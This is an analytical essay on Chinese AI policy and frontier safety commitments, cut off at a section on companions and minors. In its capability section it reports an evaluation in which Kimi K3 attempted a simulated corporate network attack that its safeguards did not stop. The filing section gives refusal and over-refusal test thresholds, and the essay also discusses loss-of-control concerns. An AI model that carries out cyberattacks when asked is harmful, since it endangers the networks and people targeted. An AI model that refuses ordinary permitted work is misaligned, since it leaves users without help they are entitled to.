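# How Chinese State Doctrine on Development and Security Shapes Frontier AI Safety Commitments

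## Who makes AI policy in China and what a frontier safety commitment is

Chinese official texts on artificial intelligence treat development and security as conditions of each other, because growth supplies the means to keep the country secure and will not last without security. Since 2024, Chinese companies have also made public commitments about the severe risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These commitments resemble ones that American and European companies made a few months earlier. People who study Chinese policy disagree about whether the official doctrine shapes what the companies promise and do, or only supplies the vocabulary. Following this disagreement requires knowing who writes the rules, what a safety commitment contains and how capable the Chinese models are.

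### The bodies that act on AI

In China the Communist Party stands above the state. Its top leaders, the Politburo and the smaller Standing Committee under General Secretary Xi Jinping, set policy direction. The State Council, which is the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns that direction into regulations and national plans. One such plan, issued in 2017, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

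Day-to-day regulation falls mostly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Sheehan and Singer (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe it in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is a state agency and also, under another name, the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, which explains why Chatham House counts it among the key Party bodies. It became known for policing what people read and post online, and its work on AI reflects that history. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

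The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry it oversees. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, tests models and brings companies together. The ministry also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the body behind the Chinese companies' safety pledge. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, so it has a say in whether a technology may leave the country.

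Technical standards come from a committee called TC260, which works under CAC guidance. Companies that will have to meet the standards help draft them. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of the committee's 2025 framework on AI risks, along with universities, research laboratories and government-linked testing bodies.

### Which documents bind

These bodies publish many documents. A speech, a standard and a pledge do not have equal force, though foreign commentary often quotes them as if they did.

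| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party decisions | Xi, the Politburo, the Central Committee | No legal duties for companies, but officials must follow the line |
| Laws | The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Binding, above all other legislation except the constitution |
| Administrative regulations | The State Council | Binding, below laws |
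| Departmental rules | The CAC and the ministries, often jointly | Binding, below laws and regulations |
| Standards | National committees such as TC260 | Binding if mandatory; otherwise advisory unless a rule or regulator relies on them |
| Frameworks and guidance | TC260 and other expert bodies | Advisory |
| Voluntary pledges | The AIIA and similar groups | No legal penalty for breach |

The formal order is a poor guide to influence at either end. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring a speech by Xi, but ministries draft their rules to fit it. An advisory standard can also become hard to avoid. Before launching a generative AI service to the public, a company must complete filing, which involves assessment and registration with the regulators. If the assessors work from the standard, the company has little choice but to meet it.

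Pledges can lead to binding rules in the same way. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes an earlier case. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a joint pledge on industry self-discipline, which became a foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Standards have moved faster. TC260 issued its first risk framework in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content were already in effect by October 2025.

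These precedents show that the Chinese system can quickly turn non-binding documents into binding rules when the Party cares about the subject. It is less clear whether it will do so for weapons risks or for loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot readily correct. The precedents cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and content labels, which all involve the flow of information, the CAC's oldest concern.

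### One Chinese word for safety and security

All of these bodies write about *anquan* (安全), a word that covers both safety (protection from accidents and malfunctions) and security (protection from enemies and deliberate attack). Chinese writers can narrow the meaning by adding another word, as in *guojia anquan* (national security) or *shengchan anquan* (safety at work), but texts on AI often use *anquan* alone.

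Article 3 of the generative AI rules that the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023 contains the clause 国家坚持发展和安全并重. A translator might write "The state gives equal weight to development and safety," which will make an English reader think of products that work as intended, and perhaps of models that get out of control. If 安全 is translated as "security" instead, the clause becomes a promise to protect the state, its networks and its information space while the economy grows. The Chinese wording allows both readings, and the officials who apply it never have to choose between them.

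Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and they are not consistent. English texts use "cybersecurity" for the *anquan* in TC260's name, while the official English title of the committee's risk framework uses "Safety". Singer also translates the name of the AIIA pledge as the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". Translation from English into Chinese can lose the distinction altogether. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a change of emphasis, but an ordinary Chinese translation would use *anquan* in both names.

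The word itself is therefore weak evidence of what a regulator or company has in mind. The risks listed under it are better evidence. TC260's framework covers nearly thirty, by Sheehan and Singer's count, ranging from forbidden political content to help with nuclear and biological weapons. The two senses of the word sometimes overlap. Sheehan and Singer describe a fear that AI could escape human control and therefore the Party's control, and Chatham House argues that "human control" in China in effect means control by Party bodies. These are outsiders' readings. But a system that nobody could shut down would threaten both the public and the Party, so at least on that risk, an official who cares only about security has reason to want much of what a safety researcher wants.

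### The Seoul commitments

A frontier safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The usual template for such promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the summit, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others.

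The signatories promised to do the following:

- Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before and during training and before release.
- Set risk thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that they would regard as intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they will tell when a model comes near one.
- Decide in advance how they will keep risks below the thresholds and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can do so.
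- Publish how they carry this out, apart from details that would increase the risk or give away sensitive commercial information, and make named roles inside the company responsible for it.

Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that would enable an untrained person to produce a dangerous pathogen. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the developer adds filters and limits access, then tests again. If users can still get around the filters and obtain the help they need, the developer doesn't release the model. This only works if the developer sets the threshold before it knows the test results, because a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable.

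Unlike the easier parts of a commitment, a threshold can put a model's release at stake. A company can hire people to attack its own model (red-teaming) and publish a summary of what they found without that risk. According to Singer, the main difference between the two sets of promises is that Seoul centres on red lines and the consequences of crossing them, while the AIIA pledge of December 2024 shares much of Seoul's language on testing and transparency but puts more weight on data, infrastructure and open-source projects. The Seoul promise has a weakness too, because each company chooses its own thresholds and no outside body can penalise it for moving them.

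Several signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published frameworks by the agreed deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. But that September, California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

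### The Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that three firms compete at the frontier in the United States, while dozens of Chinese firms produce competitive models. Eight of the Chinese firms matter most for safety commitments. Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies with other businesses to protect. The other four are younger and depend mainly on their models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot makes Kimi, and MiniMax names its models M3, M4 and so on.

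The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. The best models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both at 32. On 5 December MiniMax's new M4 scored 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*; the previous MiniMax model had 19. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported that this put M4 level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies have also released stronger models since October, so M4's score does not mean that the gap between Chinese and American models has closed.

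Results vary considerably between tasks, which averages don't show. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model, including American ones, on a test of work in a computer terminal. On scientific research tasks, it scored 34 percent, compared with 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The measured gap also depends on who sets the test. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference between the two countries' top models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Artificial Analysis, which counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, put the best open-weight model 3 points behind the leader on its previous index and 12 points behind on the current one. Most of the current index uses private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot train on, so the wider gap could mean that Chinese companies had tuned their models to public tests. But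 the index also added research tasks on which those models do badly, and that alone could account for part of the change.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. That calculation predates the autumn 2026 releases. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The lag looks shorter for hacking skills. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

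The two governments' institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulation had no active defenders, but the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

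On most of these measures, the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the frontier. That matters for safety commitments because a risk threshold is defined by what a model can do, regardless of who reaches it first. If an American model crosses a threshold in January, a Chinese developer may well face the same decision by the summer.

### From doctrine to practice

A developer's actions at that point are the end of a chain that starts with doctrine in leaders' speeches and Party decisions. The CAC and the ministries turn the doctrine into rules that impose duties. TC260 turns those duties into standards that list risks to look for and tests to run. CAICT and the AIIA bring companies together to pledge things that no rule yet requires. The last step is company practice, which includes the tests a company runs on a new model, what it publishes and whether it ever holds back a release.

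The doctrine can lose force at any of these links. A rule may open by giving development and *anquan* equal weight but then regulate little besides content, and a company may sign a pledge without changing its practices. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also thought growing technical detail on risks and countermeasures might be giving substance to talk of safety that had until then been mostly symbolic.

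## What the doctrine on development and security says

Xi Jinping gave the doctrine its lasting form in a speech on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new Commission for National Security. In the official English text, Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development. He reasoned that only a prosperous country can build a strong army, and only a strong army can safeguard the country. He did not mention AI in the speech.

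The idea that development depends on security predates the 2014 wording. In November 2013, explaining why the Party needed the commission, Xi called national security and social stability the premise of reform and development. The passage opens 兰州大学's *习近平总书记关于坚持总体国家安全观重要论述摘编* (2025), a Lanzhou University reader for Party study groups. Xi did not yet say there that security also depends on development. The 2014 wording made the dependence mutual, which later allowed officials to treat slow technological progress as a danger in itself.

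### From a security speech to the five-year plans

In the 2014 speech, Xi also set out the "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观), the Party's official account of what security covers. He named eleven fields, including military, economic, cultural, information, and science and technology security. Under this approach, the people's security is the ultimate goal, and political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power, is the fundamental task. The Party Congress of October 2017 adopted the approach as part of its basic strategy, according to Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security*. The list has since grown to 20 fields, according to Our China Story's *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed*. This definition is so broad that almost any important technology raises a security question.

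In February 2017 Xi told a meeting on national security to "coordinate development and security". That verb, 统筹, has been the usual one in official documents since. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, put the full phrase, 统筹发展和安全, at the head of its part on national security, which brought it into China's main economic planning document.

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists "Ensuring both development and security" last among six core principles, after Party leadership, putting people first, high-quality development, reform, and the balance of market and government. Under this principle, officials must strengthen security as the country develops and keep conditions secure enough for development to continue. They must also prepare for worst cases and protect the country's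 "new development paradigm" with a "new security architecture", a formula from Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress. The same chapter still calls economic development "our central task" and gives security no comparable title.

### Which of the two comes first

Chinese officials and scholars use several phrases for the relation between development and security, which differ in how they rank the two.

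"Coordinate" does not rank development and security, and it leaves planners to decide how much of each to provide. "Equal emphasis" (并重) is firmer, since a policy that gave up one for the other would plainly breach it. Documents on AI usually use this phrase, including the 2023 rules on generative AI. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) points out that it also appears in the Chinese text of Xi's July 2026 speech. The official English version of that line says China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the claim of equality.

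Xi called national security a "top priority" (头等大事) in the 2014 speech and again in 2016, in a statement for the first National Security Education Day. Tsinghua University (清华大学, 2023) included the 2016 statement in a collection for the same occasion. Both times Xi was speaking of national security as a whole, so an official could not fairly quote the phrase as a ruling that AI safety outranks AI growth.

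The slogan "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展才是最大的不安全) gives the opposite ranking. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found a version of it in the title of an analysis by the AI scholar Zhang Linghan and describe it as a common phrase in Party circles. In October 2026 it reappeared in the headline of 财新网's *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一* (2026), an interview with the scientist Gong Ke in the business outlet Caixin. Gong argued that nobody should stand still for the sake of absolute safety, and recommended building ethical rules into the engineering of models and monitoring them throughout their life cycle. Zhang and Gong speak as scholars, and the slogan is absent from Xi's 2014 and 2026 speeches and from the guiding principles of the 15th plan, so it is better evidence of how some people would like officials to apply the doctrine than of the doctrine itself.

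### The argument step by step

No official text sets out the whole argument as it applies to AI. Put together from the speeches and plans, it runs roughly like this:

1. A country can protect itself only with the wealth, industry and technology that growth provides.
2. Growth needs stability, and attack or disorder at home can end it.
3. Security includes economic and technological security, so dependence on a foreign supplier for a vital technology is already a security problem.
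4. AI is a vital technology, because it is leading a new industrial revolution, and foreign governments can restrict the chips that it runs on.
5. Falling behind in AI therefore makes China less secure, even if no AI system ever does any harm there.
6. AI systems can also do enough harm to upset the stability that growth needs.
7. Rules that prevent such harm therefore protect growth.

The claim about falling behind is persuasive in large part because of China's history. Sheehan explains in a note to the 2026 speech that, in the Party's account, China suffered a "century of humiliation" largely because it had missed the industrial revolution and was too weak to resist foreign powers. American export controls on chips give the claim a present-day example. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Asia Society, thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat.

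Official writing about safety rules relies on metaphors in which safety supports development. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, extends the comparison by saying that development needs speed, that steadiness is its foundation, and that a horse without reins may run wild. The headline of *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), in the Party newspaper People's Daily, describes security as an escort for AI's development. Advocates of safety have used the same reasoning. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), which defends two international statements on AI risk, says the purpose of controlling risk is to keep development steady, not to hinder it.

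The two conclusions can conflict when a safety measure would slow development. Suppose a developer wants three more months to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. The delay makes China less secure if falling behind is a security risk, but it also makes China more secure if an outbreak would wreck the economy. An official weighing the two has to estimate how likely the outbreak is and how much three months matter, and the doctrine provides neither estimate. The doctrine also doesn't settle which harms are realistic, so someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction can accept all its general statements about development and security and still see no need for a risk threshold.

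### The Politburo session of April 2025

About every six weeks the Politburo holds a study session, where an expert lectures on one subject and Xi speaks. AI was the subject in October 2018 and again on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek surprised the world with its R1 model. The public record of the second session is *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua.

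Most of the summary concerns growth and self-reliance. Xi acknowledged that China still had gaps to close, and asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and foundational software. He wanted more computing power, shared data, government procurement, finance for technology companies and AI education at every level. One paragraph near the end deals with risk, where Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity. He called for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

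The word "controllable" (可控) appears in both parts. Xi wanted chips and software to be *autonomously* controllable, meaning not dependent on foreigners. In the paragraph on risk, he wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. Because the same word describes both aims, an official can present work on domestic chips as a contribution to safety.

Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In a *Forum* of short comments on the session from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented. A full paragraph on safety was also unusual, since such summaries usually give it a sentence or two. But Xi named no technology or scenario, and they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Helen Toner of Georgetown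 University was struck by how closely the summary matched earlier Party messages. It contained nothing about large language models or artificial general intelligence, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition. Scott Singer was more hopeful. He saw the passage as Xi's most direct acknowledgment of safety concerns up to then and a sign that a minority in Chinese technology policy was gaining influence.

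Wagner and Zhou's reading needs the least evidence to support it. The leadership devoted more space to risk than before, but a regulator could cite the paragraph equally well to support rules on deepfakes or tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

When Shanghai held the first World AI Conference in 2018, Xi sent a letter. In it he called AI an opportunity that would also raise new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and governance, as Thome (2026) recounts in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. On 17 July 2026 he attended for the first time, and gave what Sheehan considers his most detailed treatment of AI to date. The official English text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), has four "observations":

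- **Development.** Countries should seize a rare opportunity, encourage open source and collaboration, and put AI to use throughout industry.
- **Security.** They should take AI's risks seriously, set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI always under human control.
- **Civilisation.** AI should not erode the diversity of cultures.
- **Governance.** The United Nations should have an important role, and poorer countries should get help to build their own capacity, partly through the newly founded WAICO.

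In the passage on security, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Sheehan reads this as an indirect criticism of the United States. The complaint is awkward because Xi's own security theory covers 20 fields. He also treats a lead in technology as a matter of national security, much as American officials do when they restrict chip exports.

Sheehan found that the speech only restated existing policy on open source, and he would have expected a warmer endorsement if the leadership were fully settled on it. He thought the end of the speech was more significant. Xi quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, then turned to the "staggering speed" of AI and the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the original Chinese, Xi said that the faster the technology advances, the more precisely governments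 must regulate it and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. The official translation obscures this proportional relationship. On the Chinese wording, rapid progress is a reason for more safety work, but Xi did not say that it could also be a reason to slow down.

What Xi meant by losing control is less clear. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In January, at another Politburo session, he had raised the subject about future technologies in general. Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and doubts that Chinese leaders had in mind what foreign safety researchers call alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend. Sheehan warns that Chinese texts also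 use the phrase for malfunctioning industrial machinery. He is similarly cautious about "emergency response", because China's first technical document on it for generative AI dealt mainly with forbidden content.

Even so, the speech gave risk more prominence than earlier ones had. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that safety used to come last in leaders' remarks, if they mentioned it at all. In July it was the second of four themes and returned in the conclusion. Lu said this was because Chinese models had come close to the frontier, which made their risks less remote and gave Beijing more reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

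### Whether the doctrine guides policy

If the doctrine guides policy, it should help explain why China has regulated AI strictly at some times and lightly at others. Singer and Sheehan attribute those swings to two other factors, the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. In their account, leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

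| Era | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, minimal regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Large fines and investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, delay of a general AI law |
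| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI startups down by almost half in a year | Rapid adoption, but also labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek |

The crackdown shows how far state control could go. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute, and nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry. After ChatGPT appeared and the economy faltered, the government softened its draft rules on generative AI within three months of issuing them.

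Singer and Sheehan write that leaders' confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, when DeepSeek's success coincided with a weak economy. Their figures fit this claim less well for the Go-Go Era, when the economy was growing steadily but leaders believed that China was behind and regulated little. Confidence correctly predicts how much leaders regulated in all three completed eras, while growth does so in only two. That would make confidence the better predictor, but three cases are very few, and Singer and Sheehan already knew how each era had turned out when they chose where it began and ended.

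If confidence does matter more, control should be tightening now. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers found the 15th plan confident in tone, whereas five years earlier Chinese science officials worried about falling too far behind. But demand is sluggish, according to the plan, and a weak economy is still a reason to loosen control. After Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected stricter rules and more testing of models before release.

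Another, simpler explanation for part of the loosening after 2022 may be that the danger regulators cared about most turned out smaller than they had feared. Singer and Sheehan suggest that a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage to the Party than a viral post, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) summarizes a Politburo meeting on internet control. In their introduction to it, Georgetown's translators judged that Xi saw AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

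The sceptic's case is that none of these explanations requires the doctrine. Xi's 2014 formula was in force through all four eras. Officials were coordinating development and security both when they broke up the tutoring industry and when they gave AI companies more room. Because the formula stayed the same, it cannot explain why policy changed. It would also have suited either decision, so nobody could have used it to predict which one was coming.

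The idea is not uniquely Chinese either. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, called the choice between safety and speed a false one, according to *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡, 2026), an article in the official Science and Technology Daily. If an American executive can reach much the same formula independently of the Party, the formula can hardly explain what is distinctive about Chinese regulation.

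The sceptic is right about how strict policy will be. Those who take the doctrine seriously can reply that it affects policy earlier, when officials and their advisers decide which arguments to put forward. Sheehan notes that tying a project directly to Xi's words helps in regulatory disputes and grant applications. People began doing this within two days of the July speech. In 新华社's *促进共同繁荣 维护共同安全* (2026), a Xinhua report of reactions, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used the image of the horse to call for a firm safety baseline alongside speed. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, promised to carry out the spirit of the speech by working on open source with developers around the world.

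These examples also help the sceptic, since a laboratory director and a company founder each found support in the same speech for what they already wanted. But both needed to show that the speech supported them. Scholars and companies that wanted lighter rules on generative AI in 2023 were under the same pressure. Zhang's title presented the failure to develop as a threat to security, and so argued for growth on security grounds.

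A better test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. The doctrine should make it hard for a Chinese official to agree, because a general slowdown would sacrifice development. It should also make it hard to reply that safety is a matter for the companies, as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was arguing in Washington. Chinese officials took a position between the two. 政知见's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question by repeating Xi's sentence about faster progress and better safeguards. Two days later Chen Gang, the Party secretary of Guangxi, told ministers from Southeast Asia that risk was no reason to give up developing AI, and that countries had to learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. That month TC260 also issued the third version of its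 risk framework. Hu's article in Science and Technology Daily ended by advising against both neglecting safety and paying too much attention to it.

The pattern fits the reply but doesn't prove that the doctrine shaped it, since a government that wanted to overtake the United States would reject a slowdown with or without a doctrine. The limits also seem looser for scientists than for officials. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview, headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained to a People's Daily commentator why safety should be the top priority in superintelligence work. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

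The doctrine probably affects frontier AI most by requiring anyone who wants a company to hold back a model to show that releasing it would endanger China's stability or growth. This is fairly easy to show for a model that helps criminals attack banks or make a pathogen, and much harder for one that might someday escape human control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the Asia Society's account of the July conference, similarly describes proposals about loss of control as unlikely to win support, and joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse as having better prospects. However, Chinese officials may simply find loss of control less believable than misuse, and use the doctrine only as a respectable way to say so.

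## How binding rules turn the doctrine into duties for developers

In July 2023, Chinese agencies made the doctrine part of a binding AI rule by putting the "equal emphasis" clause into Article 3 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text from AGORA). The Measures cover chatbots, image generators and similar services. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and, despite the word "interim", are still China's main rules on generative AI.

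The Measures are departmental rules, which limits their force in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报 (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026), says judges in a copyright case may cite the Measures to show how careful a developer should have been, but cannot base a finding of infringement on them.

Developers' duties come from later articles, since Article 3 itself does not require them to do anything. Officials rewrote several of those later articles between the April 2023 draft and the final text in July.

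### How the draft became softer

The CAC published its draft less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, thought some of the draft's requirements might be impossible to meet. It required providers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, although language models learn from text scraped from millions of websites. It also required the output to be "true and accurate", but nobody knew how to stop the models from making things up.

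| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption; developing a product for the public was covered | Exempt as long as the mainland public does not get the service |
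| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model and report to the regulator, with no deadline |
| Penalty where other laws are silent | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan possible | Warning, public criticism, order to correct, then suspension |

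The draft required answers to be accurate, so any false answer would have breached it. The final text only requires companies to make an effort to prevent false answers. A regulator therefore has to show that a company did too little, which a company with a testing team can usually dispute.

The political duties did not soften in the same way. Article 4 still requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Party's official list of national virtues, and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

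The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging to innovation than the draft. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, described "a degree of rebalancing" in its commentary *Full steam ahead*, pointing to the statement that development and security are equally important and to a new section supporting innovation. The formula therefore entered the rules together with concessions to industry, and "equal emphasis" in this case meant giving development more weight than the CAC had in April.

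The involvement of other agencies may explain the softer final text. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the ministries responsible for education, science and industry also signed the final version. According to Sheehan, the CAC usually writes a draft and then brings in other agencies, which gives them a reason to help with enforcement. It presumably also gives them a chance to object. The weak economy and lobbying by companies and scholars could have produced the softer text without any doctrine, but the formula gave the security regulator and the planning agency wording they could both accept.

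### How a chatbot gets through filing

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators read this broadly enough to include any general chatbot, so a company that has trained its own model must do both to offer one to the public. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model completes a simpler registration with the provincial office of the CAC.

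The Measures don't specify what the assessment should contain. TC260 set that out in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025 and kept the main tests. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but reviewers work from it, so the Hangzhou company will too.

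1. **Training data.** The company samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. After collection, staff inspect at least 4,000 items chosen at random, of which at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
2. **Answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 listed risks. Staff put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
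3. **Refusals.** From a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, the company draws at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of these.
4. **Excessive refusals.** Another bank of at least 500 questions covers subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, on which the model should give an answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of at least 300.
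5. **Review.** The company sends its report to the provincial office, which tries out the model and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list, and the company displays the filing number.

The limit on excessive refusals is the part of the procedure that comes closest to expressing the doctrine as a number. Without it, a cautious company could pass by training its chatbot to avoid every sensitive subject, which would make the product much less useful. But the subjects in the question bank used to test this limit also show that the authorities want chatbots to give approved answers about China, which serves political control as much as development.

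The algorithm filing goes into a separate registry that the CAC created for recommendation algorithms. Developers have to disclose how they train and deploy an algorithm, including the datasets, and submit a self-assessment of its security. The public sees a shorter version of the filing. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app because each algorithm in it needed its own.

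A company that needs the CAC to accept its filing before launch is in much the same position as an applicant for a licence, even though "filing" sounds like notification. The procedure has also spread to new kinds of product. In July 2026, seven generative AI services that run on the phone itself completed filing, according to a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

A company's duties continue after launch. If its chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it. For violations, Article 21 refers to the penalties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and a serious violation can lead to suspension of the service. Suspension may harm a young company with only one product more than a fine would.

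Enforcement has been extensive. Merits & Tree reported in July 2026 that the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. 检察日报 reported two cases that illustrate what authorities pursue. In September 2025, police penalised a training-data supplier that had processed people's faces without the legally required privacy assessment. A month earlier, prosecutors in Shanghai had found that a company's model would draw soldiers with cigarettes, tattoos and revealing clothes, which they considered seriously damaging to the image of the armed forces.

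### Companions and minors

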